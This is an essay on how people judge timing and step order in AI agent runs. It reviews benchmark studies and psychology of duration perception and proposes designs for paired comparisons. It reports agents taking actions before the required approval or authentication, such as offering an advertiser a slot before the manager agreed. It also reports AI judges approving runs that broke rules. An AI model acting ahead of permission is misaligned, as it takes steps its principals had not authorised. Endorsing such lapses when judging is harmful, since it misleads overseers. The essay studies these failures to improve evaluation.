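# Eliciting human judgments about timing and ordering in long-horizon agent behavior

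## What timing and ordering judgments are and why final outcomes miss them

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a database, sending an email, waiting for a reply, or changing a record. A long-horizon task may take hundreds of actions and last for hours. Developers test and train agents on such tasks partly by asking people which of two attempts went better. A judgment about timing or ordering concerns when the agent acted and in what sequence, rather than what it did or what resulted.

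A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations during one run. A trace is the written log of a trajectory, with or without clock times. Many developers use the two words interchangeably, as does Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents. The difference matters for timing because every trajectory has a duration, but a trace may not record it. The guide defines the outcome as the state of the environment when the run ends. Even if an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

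A rater is a person who compares, scores or labels trajectories. In a pairwise comparison, the rater looks at two trajectories and picks the better one or, if the form allows it, calls a tie. Developers can fit a reward model to many such choices. A reward model is a function that scores trajectories, with higher scores for the kind people tended to prefer. Before trusting the choices, developers usually want to know whether different raters make the same ones. An agreement coefficient measures how far raters agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

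### Order, deadline, delay and moment

Suppose a company asks an agent to back up the customer table, get a manager's approval, delete the old records, and send staff a notice by 17:00. Four runs might go like this.

| Run | Backup finishes | Agent asks for approval | Manager approves | Agent deletes records | Agent sends notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 16:30 | 16:32 | 16:40 | 16:45 | 16:50 |
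| X | 16:30 | 16:40 | 16:45 | 16:32 | 16:50 |
| Y | 16:30 | 16:32 | 16:40 | 16:45 | 17:06 |
| Z | 15:52 | 16:32 | 16:40 | 16:45 | 16:50 |

Run W is correct. All four runs leave the same database, so a check that compares the final database with the expected one gives all of them full marks.

Run X breaks an ordering constraint, a requirement that one action come before or after another. Its database matches run W's only because the manager happened to say yes. If the manager had refused at 16:45, the records would already have been gone for thirteen minutes. Some changes of order are not faults, however. For example, the agent could have asked for approval before making the backup without harming anyone.

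Run Y misses a deadline, a time by which an action must have happened. It also has a longer delay than run W, because the notice goes out 21 minutes after the deletion instead of five. A rater who prefers W to Y may be objecting to either the missed deadline or the longer delay.

Run Z breaks no stated rule, but it may be at fault for a delay, which is the time between when an action becomes possible or due and when the agent does it. The backup was ready at 15:52, and the agent asked for approval 40 minutes later. A delay is measured from an event, whereas a deadline is a fixed clock time. *SentinelBench* (2026), a set of tasks in which an agent watches for something to happen, treats delay as a separate quantity by plotting when the agent finished against when the awaited event occurred. It is hard to vary a delay without changing other timings. For run Z to wait 40 minutes and still send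 its notice at 16:50, the backup had to finish earlier; otherwise every step after the wait would have moved closer to the deadline.

None of the four runs isolates the remaining judgment, which is when to act. An agent can respect the order, meet the deadline and still delete records while the sales team is working in the table. Sometimes the agent should wait. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks on a simulated smartphone, includes one in which the agent must message the user's colleagues to ask who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. Ordering at once or after ten minutes would be wrong. The automatic checker accepts a timed action from 5 seconds before the due moment to 25 seconds after it. A human rater will also have an acceptable window, the span of time in which they would accept the action, and it may extend well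 beyond the moment they consider best.

An agent can be late for different reasons. In *Gaia2* the clock keeps running while the model thinks. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting passed 0.0% of the time-sensitive tasks, and 34.4% when Froger and colleagues stopped counting its thinking time. Much of its failure therefore came from slowness rather than a poor choice of moment. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), which places an agent in a simulated office for a working day, removes this factor by counting every turn as 30 simulated seconds, whichever model is being tested. A missed deadline there is "a failure of ordering or judgment, not of speed". *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), which studies agents that operate graphical interfaces, makes finer distinctions. The agent may have missed a change on the screen, committed itself to a decision that was already out of date,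 or decided well and delivered the action too late. A rater who sees only "17:06" in a log cannot tell which of these happened, and may blame the agent for a slow server.

### What a perfect outcome score can hide

The order of an agent's actions sometimes changes the final state. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes two runs of a retail task that involved a return and an exchange. In one run the return went through first, so the purchase no longer counted as delivered and the shop's system rejected the exchange. In the other the exchange went first, and only that run matched the expected database. An outcome check misses an ordering fault when the environment accepts the actions in either order, as much real software does. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) constructs traces in which every call is legitimate on its own and the only fault is in order, history or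 count, such as a refund issued before the policy check. A guard that inspected one call at a time missed all of them.

Some benchmark designers acknowledge this limit. *CXBench* (2026), which covers customer service in regulated industries, gives each run separate verdicts for outcome and process. In a bank dispute, the outcome checker confirms that the agent filed the dispute with the right details, and the process verdict covers whether the required disclosures and steps came before the filing.

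Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, used a tool called AgentPex to check how often agents break procedure but still score well. They examined 424 traces from the tau-squared benchmark, in which an agent serves simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. The benchmark gives a reward of 1 when the final database and the agent's messages to the customer match hand-written answers, and 0 otherwise. AgentPex first uses a language model to extract the rules in the agent's standing instructions, including rules of sequence such as verifying a customer's identity before changing the account. Further calls to the model then compare the trace with those rules, and with a plan that the model has predicted for the task. Of 58 traces by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect reward, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation.

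In one of those traces, a customer named Sophia had seven flight reservations and suspected that some were duplicates. The agent cancelled the two that clashed with others, the refunds were recorded, and the agent received full marks on the benchmark. But it had violated its instructions four times by writing to Sophia and calling a tool in the same message. It also skipped a step in the predicted plan, which was to reload the reservations and confirm that the cancellations had taken effect.

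For timing and ordering, the kinds of violation matter more than the 83%. Across successful and unsuccessful Claude traces, putting text and a tool call in one message, as in Sophia's case, was by far the most frequent violation, with 449 of 723 instances, spread over 128 of 140 traces. Claude also skipped a re-check after changing something 30 times, did arithmetic without the required calculator 11 times and made subjective comments 7 times. OpenAI's o4-mini changed accounts without authenticating the customer 7 times, which neither of the other two models did. Most of these are protocol violations. The skipped re-checks and authentications do bear on sequence, but the steps are missing rather than misplaced, and none of the kinds that Sharma and colleagues count concerns clock time. Pairs such as W and X, which contain the same actions in a different order, are a narrower case. The AgentPex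 figures show that an agent can get a perfect outcome score while following the procedure badly, but they do not give a rate for wrong order or lateness. The human check on the tool was also small. People reviewed 13 flagged violations, all from the telecom tasks, and found no false alarms.

The gap has persisted in models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found violations in 27% to 78% of the successful runs of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the predecessor of the tau-squared benchmark. They counted false statements to customers as well as forbidden actions, so their figure also covers more than timing. They read all 131 suspect airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94% of them. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act on behalf of patients, 921 of 1,974 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of those 921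 broke a procedural rule. The share that broke a rule rose from 11% in the easiest settings to 45% in the hardest. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases and broke a rule in 36% of the runs it completed, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Of the permission failures, 82% concerned the patient's consent, which is of little use unless it is given before the act it covers.

Barres and colleagues provide the best current example of a fault of order in the strict sense. Their agent plays the programming director of a television station on a day when a network broadcast displaces a local show. It updates the listings and informs everyone who needs to know. In two of three runs it also offers an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager has agreed. In one run the advertiser replies as if the slot were available, and the agent's later correction does not undo the offer. This is the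 same fault as in run X, except that the setting is an office and someone outside the company has already acted on the premature step.

Anthropic's engineers are more sceptical of judging the path at all. Their guide reports that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls made tests too rigid, since agents regularly find valid routes that the designer had not thought of, and advises that it is often better to grade what the agent produced. This objection is sound against a test that would fail an agent for asking approval before making the backup, but much weaker against a constraint that exists for a reason, like approval before deletion. *Gaia2* suggests a workable compromise, in which the checker enforces order only where one action depends on another and allows independent goals to be completed in any order. People still have to decide which dependencies count. If raters look only at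 results, runs W, X, Y and Z all tie, and a reward model fitted to those ties learns nothing about timing.

### Noticing, caring and agreeing

A rater who calls W and X equally good may have overlooked that the approval came late, or may have noticed and thought it unimportant. Other raters might also judge the pair differently. Studies often report a single number that combines whether raters noticed the timing, how much they thought it mattered, and how much they agreed with each other.

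Whether a judge can notice a fault depends first on what the judge sees. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs of a simulated refund desk and introduced one fault into each copy, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the fault types left the agent's final reply unchanged. A mid-sized language model that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the corresponding clean runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. When the same model was shown the full steps and told to check each one, it caught every fault of those four types and flagged none of 100 clean runs.

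People do no better without a record of the agent's actions. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked nine raters to judge from an AI system's written output alone whether it had followed an instruction about method, such as opening each file individually. They identified none of the 15 sessions in which it had followed the instruction. Their agreement coefficient was 0.13, not far above chance. The result might have been quite different if they had seen the log of tool calls, so it reflects what they were shown more than their ability.

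Whether judges care about a lapse is harder to isolate, and the most useful attempt so far used AI judges. Barres and colleagues gave five language models 446 office runs without the list of things to check and asked only whether the agent had handled the workday well. Four of the five rejected just 22% to 38% of the failed runs. In their reasons for approving failed runs, the models did not mention the lapse in 47% of cases, named it as a problem but let it pass in 14%, and described the act that broke the rule and called it right in 39%. On the television task, all 30 readings of the two faulty days were favourable. In 19 of them the judge described the unapproved offer and endorsed it, once on the ground that "the slot is hers to schedule". More attentive reading would not have changed those 19 verdicts. The split between not noticing and not caring is approximate, because a judge can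 notice a lapse without mentioning it, and human raters may not divide in the same proportions.

Finally, agreement measures how often raters give the same answer, and it can be high or low regardless of what they noticed. Two human reviewers in the same project, working from the written checks, gave the same answer on 90.4% of them. The agreement coefficient was only 0.61, because one answer was so common that two reviewers would have matched about three-quarters of the time by chance. These reviewers also had a stated standard to apply, which a rater comparing run W with run Z does not have.

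If raters see traces of W and Y without clock times, they will probably all call the pair a tie, but that agreement will not show how they regard a late notice. Once the times are added, some may treat 17:06 as a broken promise while others do not mind a six-minute delay. Agreement then falls even though the raters have more information. A better display can help raters who missed the delay, but it will not resolve disagreement about how much six minutes matter.

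## Studies in which only the timing varies

To learn whether people can judge timing, an experimenter has to hold the rest of the agent's behaviour fixed. A timing-only pair is two trajectories with the same actions and content that differ only in order, deadline or delay. No published study appears to have given human raters such pairs from long agent runs. The nearest experiments use shorter material, such as a group chat or a video of someone cooking, and vary how much time passes or when a fixed message arrives.

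### A longer gap before the same question

Information goes stale at different speeds, and an agent has to decide when to look it up again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) presents TicToc, a dataset of human judgments about that decision. Each conversation ends with a question the agent could answer from an earlier lookup or by calling the tool again. A language model wrote the conversations from hand-made examples in 76 settings, and 1,864 passed automatic and manual checks. The team then made three versions of each, identical except for the time that passes before the last question. The gaps average three minutes, three days and three months for slow-changing facts such as tax brackets, and three seconds, three minutes and three hours for fast-changing ones such as share prices.

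Raters used a four-point scale from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (make a fresh tool call), with 1 and 2 for leaning toward one or the other. At least five people judged each version. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among raters, was 0.857, which is high for a subjective judgment.

Several features of the study probably raised that figure. An instruction page told raters to watch a badge showing the elapsed time and explained that share prices go out of date faster than a list of United Nations members. Raters then saw each conversation with all three gaps together. The agreement therefore reflects how people answer when they have been told to consider elapsed time, and they might not have noticed the gap unprompted.

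Cheng and colleagues also expected each rater's answers to stay the same or move towards a fresh call as the gap grew. They tolerated one reversal among the 20 conversations in a survey and rejected the whole submission, without pay, if there were more than two. They do not explain what happened at exactly two. This rule is a reasonable way to catch people who click at random, but it also ensures that nearly all the remaining raters shift in the same direction as the gap grows, which raises alpha.

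The team also removed unclear cases. From 5,592 samples (three gaps for each of 1,864 conversations), it dropped every one with an average score between 0.5 and 2.5, leaving 3,016. When raters split evenly between the two extremes, the average falls in the middle, so this rule removed the samples on which people disagreed most, along with those that everyone considered a close call.

Cheng and colleagues report alpha as the "overall" agreement immediately after describing this cut, but do not specify whether it covers all 5,592 samples or only the 3,016 clear ones. A rough calculation suggests that it covers only the clear ones. I assume five raters per sample and an alpha computed from squared differences on the 0-to-3 scale. On the clear samples, alpha would be near 0.857 if one or two of the five raters typically chose a score one step from the extreme, as in 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. For alpha to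 be that high on all 5,592, the raters of a typical dropped sample would have to stay within about one step of each other, as in 1, 1, 1, 2, 2. That is possible, but samples in which even one rater chose the opposite extreme would have to be rare. Until someone recomputes alpha on the full set, I would read 0.857 as agreement about clear cases.

The paper also appears to swap its two class labels. A rating of 3 means a fresh tool call, so an average below 0.5 should mean that raters preferred a direct answer. But the paper labels those 1,112 samples as cases where raters preferred the tool, and the 1,904 samples with averages above 2.5 as cases where they preferred no tool. An appendix on training repeats the original scale, so the mistake is more likely in the labels than in the scale. It does not affect alpha, but it makes it unclear which answer was more common.

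TicToc shows that elapsed time can change which action people want when every word of the conversation stays the same. A comparison of runs W and Y would test something different. In TicToc, the time passes because the user was away, and raters choose the agent's next action without judging whether the agent was late.

Some questions about elapsed time have a clear right answer, so raters don't need to vote on them. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, kept a conversation about a dated event fixed and changed only the date of the follow-up. In one example, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May and returns on 5 June to ask how to plan the evening. Advice to fast beforehand would have been right on 5 May but is now useless. Rules and automated judges scored the 940 responses, so the study has no data on human agreement. Items of this kind would still be useful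 alongside TicToc's, because a rater who recommends fasting in June has misread the dates, whereas a rater who would check the weather again after three hours may be cautious.

### Delays that nobody points out

TicToc's raters knew that the study was about time. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people worked on writing or advice tasks with the same model. Each person experienced only one delay, of 2, 9 or 20 seconds, before an answer began to appear. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did. Participants often took the wait as a sign that the model was deliberating, although long waits sometimes made them frustrated or doubtful.

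People who experience several speeds can react in the opposite way. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 participants talked to agents with different delays. Nobody had told them about the delays, but their ratings of response time differed between every pair of delay levels. Speed was the main reason 25 participants gave for choosing their favourite agent, and 22 cited slowness for their least favourite.

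The two experiments differ in task and setting, so the contrast cannot be attributed entirely to whether people judged one delay alone or several together. It still matters for anyone building pairs like W and Z, because a 40-minute wait might look like negligence beside a prompt run and like care when a rater sees it alone. If raters only report which run was better overall, the delay may also have changed their opinion of the work itself.

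### The same sentence at six moments

The most tightly controlled of these studies concerns spoken guidance. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used recordings in which an instructor watches through a camera worn by someone making coffee, a mug cake or pinwheels, and tells them what to do. The team took 79 instructor utterances from 31 sessions and placed each at six moments. One was when the instructor actually spoke. Another was the moment the annotations marked as preferable. For a reply, this was the end of the user's turn, and for an unprompted remark, it was the point at which there was enough evidence to speak. The other four ranged from too early to, in some cases, too late.

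Raters watched the recording only up to the candidate moment, then scored the timing of the same synthesized sentence from 0 to 10, where 5 was borderline and 6 acceptable. The interface hid which moment was which. The three raters gave 1,415 usable ratings of 474 moments.

Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the moments rather than from noise or differences between raters. The correlation was 0.663 for a single rater and 0.855 for the mean of three. Both figures come from the same ratings and are linked by a standard formula. Someone who plans to use one rater per item should expect the lower figure, or possibly less.

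All three raters co-wrote the paper. They had practised on 12 other events, and they rated moments chosen to test timing windows that their own project had designed. An intraclass correlation also rises when the items differ more, and some moments here were deliberately placed in the middle of the user's speech or after the advice had stopped being useful. On average the raters found 146 of the 474 moments unacceptable. Six moments that were all plausible would probably have produced less agreement. The relevant times were only seconds long, so the result does not show whether people would agree about a 40-minute wait in an office.

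Zhao and colleagues annotated a window for each sentence, from the end of the user's turn or the first sign of need to the last useful moment. They compared it with a fixed window, from six seconds before the instructor's actual remark to three seconds after. The annotated windows were somewhat better at predicting which moments raters would accept, scoring 0.788 against 0.713, where 1 is perfect. The gain came from replies, where the fixed window included 61 moments that raters rejected, 39 of them while the user was still talking.

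However, raters judged some moments inside the window to be better than others. Their ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with a score that falls steadily from the preferred moment towards the edges of the window, compared with 0.65 for a score that records only whether the moment is inside or outside it. A form that records only whether the timing was acceptable would therefore miss these differences.

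### One best turn or a range of good ones

Whereas *FLUID* gave raters moments to score, *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) let people choose the moment themselves. Its benchmark, PITCH, comes from 35 typed conversations among groups of two to four people who discussed research or planned a trip or event. After chatting for 15 to 25 minutes, participants wrote factual messages that an AI could usefully have contributed, such as the price of a hotel. Each group member then marked the best turn after which to insert each message, along with the earliest and latest acceptable turns, or chose to leave the message out. The 384 messages received 1,091 judgments, only 44 of which were to leave the message out.

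Participants agreed on the exact best turn for 30% of messages. For 54%, all the best turns they chose were within two turns of one another, but for the 10% with the widest spread, the earliest and latest were at least 19 turns apart. The acceptable windows overlapped for 77% of messages, so at least one turn was acceptable to everyone who had placed the message. The overlap was typically three turns long, in conversations with a median length of 52 turns.

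Wang and colleagues give a good explanation for the wide spreads. In one conversation, a suggestion about snacks fitted both when someone first mentioned food and when the subject came up again much later. Averaging the two placements would give a turn in between that nobody chose. The same could happen when raters decide when an agent should remind a manager about an approval. One rater might choose after an hour of silence and another just before the manager leaves for the day, though both could accept either time.

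The 77% is also not corrected for windows that overlap by chance, as an agreement coefficient would be. Smaller groups also find a common turn more easily. In the planning chats, where the median group had two people, 86% of messages had a shared window, compared with 71% in the research discussions, where the median group had three. The types of conversation differ in other ways, so group size may not explain the whole gap. Chance does not explain all the agreement, though, because when a shared window existed, a turn picked at random fell inside it only 7.6% of the time.

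Participants could revise their choices after seeing what the others had picked, and this raised agreement. Before the discussion, a participant's best turn matched that of another group member 31.3% of the time on average, and fell inside the other's window 67.7% of the time. Afterwards, the figures were 40.6% and 76.1%. People kept their original best turn in 85% of the judgments they revisited, so they usually did not defer to the group. The pre-discussion figures are the better comparison for a project in which raters work alone.

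The right width for the window depends on the action, and experimenters can sometimes measure it without collecting opinions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) varied when a clarification arrived during a long agent run. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the run, as the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts fell from 0.78 to the level reached without any clarification. Clarifying an input helped until about halfway. After the midpoint, asking for any kind of clarification did worse than never asking.

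Results like these can be used to check raters. If raters call a question about the goal well timed when the agent asks it 40% of the way through a run, they are accepting a question that came too late to help. They may have other reasons to accept it, such as wanting to be consulted, but they have misjudged its usefulness.

### Judging live and judging in hindsight

PITCH's participants placed the messages after the conversation was over, so they knew which topics would come back and when the group would settle on a hotel. An agent or a person in the live chat would have had to decide without knowing any of this.

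To see how much difference this makes, Wang and colleagues recruited lay raters from outside the groups through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. The raters read a conversation one turn at a time, with three messages waiting to be sent, and chose at each turn whether to send any of them or continue. They could not take a message back. The team also tested 15 language models in 28 configurations, both live and with the full conversation in view.

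| Who placed the message | What they could see | Matched a participant's best turn | Inside a participant's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters | Conversation so far | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Language models | Conversation so far | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Language models | Whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Random choice of turn | Nothing | 3.7% | 25.5% |

When the lay raters mistimed a message, they usually sent it too early. They sent 39.7% of messages before any participant's window had opened, compared with 46.4% for the models. A message that fits the current topic is tempting to send, and the rater cannot know that a better opening is ten turns away.

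The models provide the cleanest evidence that hindsight matters, because the same models did both tasks and their accuracy tripled when they could see the ending. The comparison between people is much less controlled, because the hindsight judges had taken part in the conversation and the live judges were strangers to it. The gap between them therefore reflects background knowledge as well as hindsight. Nobody has asked the same people to judge the same messages both ways.

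The lay results also need some caution. The main text reports 192 placements by 56 people, while an appendix reports 331 placements retained from 109 recruits, yet the percentages are identical. The team also removed raters who appeared to pick the first available turns without reading. This is sensible quality control, but it removes early placements and so may make the lay raters look better than they should in the comparison with models.

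Raters in *FLUID* also judged live, seeing only what had happened up to the candidate moment, but they did not have to commit to one moment. They could give one moment a 7 and a later one a 9, whereas Wang and colleagues' lay raters had to guess whether a better moment was coming. Wang and colleagues' task is closer to what an agent faces, but *FLUID*'s is better for finding out what people think of a particular moment.

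Hindsight can change a rater's verdict on order as well as timing. A rater who reads all of run X knows that the manager approved the deletion at 16:45, and may conclude that no harm was done. If the log stops at 16:32, the rater sees an agent deleting records without permission. Stopping there is fairer for judging the agent's decision, because the agent did not know the manager's answer either. For a wait such as the one in run Z, the log should stop at the end of the wait, because there is nothing to judge at the start.

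A study could easily collect both opinions by having the rater judge the action with the rest of the log hidden, then judge it again after reading the rest. The difference between the two answers would measure how much the outcome swayed the rater. The live judgment has to come first, because people cannot forget an ending they have read. For the same reason, a rater who scores several moments from one run should see them in chronological order.

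### The missing experiment on order

All these studies vary how long something takes or when it happens. None of them changes the order of an agent's steps, and no published experiment seems to have had people compare agent traces that differ only in step order. Some work comes close but doesn't show how people would judge such traces.

*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) shuffles the actions in agent runs, keeping only the first and last in place. In one shuffled run, an agent in a household simulation focuses on a potato twice in a row and later moves it without focusing on it again. A language model given the shuffled runs as examples performed about as well as it did with the originals. No people judged the shuffled runs. They would also make a poor test of judgments about order, because random shuffling produces nonsense, which a rater can reject without having any view on whether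 approval should come before deletion.

Tests of automated judges introduce faults into traces more carefully, but they seldom change the order of the steps. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists nine ways to corrupt a correct agent run, including a wrong argument, a missing step and an invented tool call. None of them reorders the steps, although the project does shuffle sentences when it tests judges on ordinary text. In Mohammadi's refund desk, the fault closest to an ordering fault is the skipped eligibility check, which a rater could notice by counting the steps.

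Real runs sometimes differ in little besides the order of their actions. Two retail runs in *PrefixGuard* have the return and the exchange in opposite orders, and both pass the benchmark's check on which actions the agent took. But they come from different models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and a rater could spot the error message from the rejected exchange without thinking about the order.

In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 people preferred an agent that asked for confirmation at intermediate points to one that asked only at the end. The two agents interrupted a different number of times, so the preference is not about timing alone. In *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021) studied how people assemble IKEA furniture. People who completed the main stages in the same order could still differ in the order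 of individual actions. If raters apply such habits when judging an agent's log, some will dislike a harmless change of order only because they would have done it differently.

### Building the pairs

An experiment on order would therefore need two kinds of swap, one between steps where the second depends on the first, as deletion depends on approval, and one between independent steps, such as the backup and the request for approval. If raters object to both swaps equally, they are reacting to an unfamiliar sequence or simply to there being a difference. If they object only to the dependent swap, that suggests they understand the constraint.

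The experimenter needs a partial order to sort steps into these two groups. A partial order specifies which steps must follow others and leaves the rest free. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) describes a statistical method for inferring one from agent logs. In its worked example, an agent carries out four steps in the order 1, 3, 4, 2. After steps 1 and 3, only step 2 has all its prerequisites complete, so the model has to treat step 4 as a random slip.

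The method would save work on long runs, but a person should check the result. If every agent in the sample happened to make the backup before asking for approval, someone reading only the logs might infer a dependency that does not exist. And if the software permits deletion without approval, nobody can learn from it that the company forbids this.

Another problem is that moving the deletion from 16:45 in run W to 16:32 in run X also lengthens the wait before the staff notice from 5 minutes to 18, even though both runs share the same set of times. A rater might therefore prefer W because of its effect on the staff. Additional runs can separate the possible reasons for the preference.

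| Run | Backup finishes | Agent asks for approval | Manager approves | Agent deletes records | Agent sends notice | Difference from run W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 16:30 | 16:32 | 16:40 | 16:45 | 16:50 | None |
| X | 16:30 | 16:40 | 16:45 | 16:32 | 16:50 | Deletion before approval |
| V | 16:32 | 16:30 | 16:40 | 16:45 | 16:50 | Request before the backup is finished |
| U | 16:17 | 16:19 | 16:27 | 16:32 | 16:50 | Correct order, 18-minute wait before the notice |
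| S | 16:46 | 16:48 | 16:56 | 17:01 | 17:06 | Whole run 16 minutes later, deadline missed |
| T | 16:30 | Never | Never | 16:45 | 16:50 | No approval at all |

Raters should compare X with U as well as with W. In both X and U, the agent deletes the records at 16:32 and notifies staff at 16:50, so the wait before the notice cannot explain a preference between them. Comparing W with V tests a harmless change in order. Comparing W with U tests a longer wait when the order is correct. Comparing W with S tests the deadline, because the notice follows the deletion by five minutes in both, which was not true of Y. The user's request should also appear 16 minutes later in the log for S, so that the agent doesn't seem to have sat idle at the start.

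T is an attention check. A rater who accepts a run with no approval either did not read the log or does not care about approval, so we can learn little about order from their answer about X. A few pairs should show W twice. If raters often report a difference between these identical runs, the experimenter should expect meaningless preferences about as often in other pairs.

After moving a step, the experimenter has to make the rest of the log consistent with the new order. Mohammadi does this by running the edited list of actions in a fresh copy of the simulated environment, so that each tool response comes from the software. The same method would work here if the simulated manager always gives the same answer. However, it does not update the agent's own messages. In some of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunds the full price but its final reply still states the smaller authorised amount,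 which gives a careful reader a second clue that the run is faulty.

Run X would have many such clues if its text came straight from W. "The manager has approved, so I am deleting the records" is false at 16:32. "May I delete the old records?" is worse at 16:40, because the agent appears to be hiding what it has done, and a rater may penalize the apparent deception instead of the order. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem in PITCH, where phrases such as "as you mentioned earlier" would have revealed a message's original position. They had a language model remove these cues from every message before the others judged it.

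For W and X, the experimenter could use the same two lines in both runs: "Deleting records older than five years" and "Approval requested for deletion of records older than five years". The agent's final summary should list the completed steps without words such as "then" or "after". Both runs need this editing, or raters may learn to recognise the altered one by its flat style. Some difference in meaning will remain whatever the wording, because it is odd to request permission after acting. That oddness is part of what makes the order wrong, so removing it completely would also remove the fault.

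KC shows each pair twice with the sides exchanged, because judges often favour one position. Its small language model gave the same verdict both times on only 63% of the English text items. Human raters could recognise a repeated pair, so it is better to give the two arrangements to different people. Each rater should also see only one pair from a given task. Someone who has read five versions of the customer-table job will know to look for the approval, and the experiment will no longer measure whether people notice it.

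KC also defines the original run as the correct answer. This works for a corrupted argument but not for a swap, because an altered run such as V may be just as good as the original, W. The correct answer for X comes from the company's rule that approval precedes deletion, and the correct answer for W against V is a tie. W against U has no correct answer unless someone has set a limit on the wait, so the result of that comparison is the raters' preferences.

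## How well people perceive and remember duration and order

The runs in the last table differ by minutes or by the position of one step. A rater who watches a recording without a clock has to judge those differences by feel or from memory, and careful instructions can only partly help. For more than a century, psychologists have measured how well people make such judgments, though mostly with tones, lights and vibrations that last a few seconds.

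### The smallest noticeable difference

The smallest change in duration that people notice is proportional to the duration itself, so they easily notice a second added to two seconds but not a second added to ten minutes. Weber's law expresses this as ΔS = k × S, where S is the size of a stimulus (here, its duration), ΔS is the smallest noticeable change, and k is a constant called the Weber fraction. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2026), in *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination*, measure ΔS as the difference between the duration that people call longer than a standard 50% of the time and the duration they call longer 75% of the time. A difference therefore counts as noticeable when people judge it correctly 75% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

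For durations of about a second, k, the smallest noticeable change as a fraction of the starting duration, is often 0.10 to 0.15 or lower, according to *Perceived Duration*, a study of attention and timing. In *Percept of the duration of a vibrotactile stimulus is altered*, twenty people compared vibrations. To notice a difference, they needed an extra 73 milliseconds on a half-second vibration and an extra 194 milliseconds on a 1.5-second one. The extra time averaged 13.1% of the starting duration over that range.

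Haigh, Apthorp and Bizo (2020), in *The role of Weber's law in human time perception*, had 24 people compare tones and obtained Weber fractions of 0.09 to 0.10 at every length from 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. This consistency is weak evidence, because the method left the fractions little room to vary. No test tone differed from its standard by more than 16%, and each fraction came from the spread in length of the tones that a person called longer. Scores could therefore range only from about 0.055, for someone who never made a mistake, to about 0.11, for someone who guessed every time, so the vibration figures are a safer guide.

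Such experiments are impractical for waits of ten minutes. Haigh and colleagues' participants each made 600 comparisons, and 600 pairs of ten-minute waits would take 200 hours. Researchers instead ask people to estimate long durations in minutes, then measure how much the estimates vary.

Droit-Volet, Monceau and colleagues (2018), in *The explicit judgment of long durations of several minutes in everyday life*, asked 59 people who stayed at home for a day with their clocks put away to estimate the minutes between two sounds from a phone. One group judged seven durations from 2 to 8 minutes and the other seven from 8 to 32, three times each. The standard deviation of the estimates was typically between 23% and 37% of their average, with no clear trend as durations grew. Lewis and Miall (2009), in *The precision of temporal judgement*, had found that this ratio shrinks steadily as durations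 grow from 68 milliseconds to 16.7 minutes, but they had only eight subjects and themselves advised caution.

The estimates also depended on the other durations a person judged. Eight minutes seemed like 10.4 to the group that judged shorter durations and 12.2 to the group that judged longer ones. Estimates bunched together at the top of the range, where 24 minutes seemed like 25.2 on average and 32 minutes like 26.8. A rater who works through a batch of slow runs may judge each delay partly against the others.

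### Ten minutes or eleven

Suppose a rater watches two recordings in full, without a clock, one with a 10-minute wait and the other with an 11-minute wait, and has to say which wait was longer. Assume the rater estimates each wait separately, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30% of the duration, which is about the middle of Droit-Volet and colleagues' range.

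The two standard deviations are then 3.0 and 3.3 minutes, and the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of √(3.0² + 3.3²), or about 4.5 minutes. The true difference of one minute is 0.22 of that, so the rater picks the longer wait 59% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other values. Its first row assumes that the Weber fraction for vibrations also holds for minutes.

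| Assumption | Chance of picking the 11-minute wait | Second wait needed to be right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Weber fraction of 13% | 70% | 11.3 minutes |
| Scatter of 23% | 62% | 12.5 minutes |
| Scatter of 30% | 59% | 13.4 minutes |
| Scatter of 37% | 57% | 14.4 minutes |

The answer is therefore no, or barely. Raters might do slightly better than this when comparing durations directly, because people round when they state a number of minutes. They could also do worse, because Droit-Volet and colleagues' participants knew they would have to judge time, whereas a rater may be absorbed in what the agent is doing.

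Some of the earlier runs are much easier to tell apart. Nobody who watches the full recordings would confuse the 40-minute wait in run Z with the two-minute wait in run W. But nobody could tell runs W and S apart without a clock, because every step in S happens exactly 16 minutes later than in W.

### Expecting the question or being surprised by it

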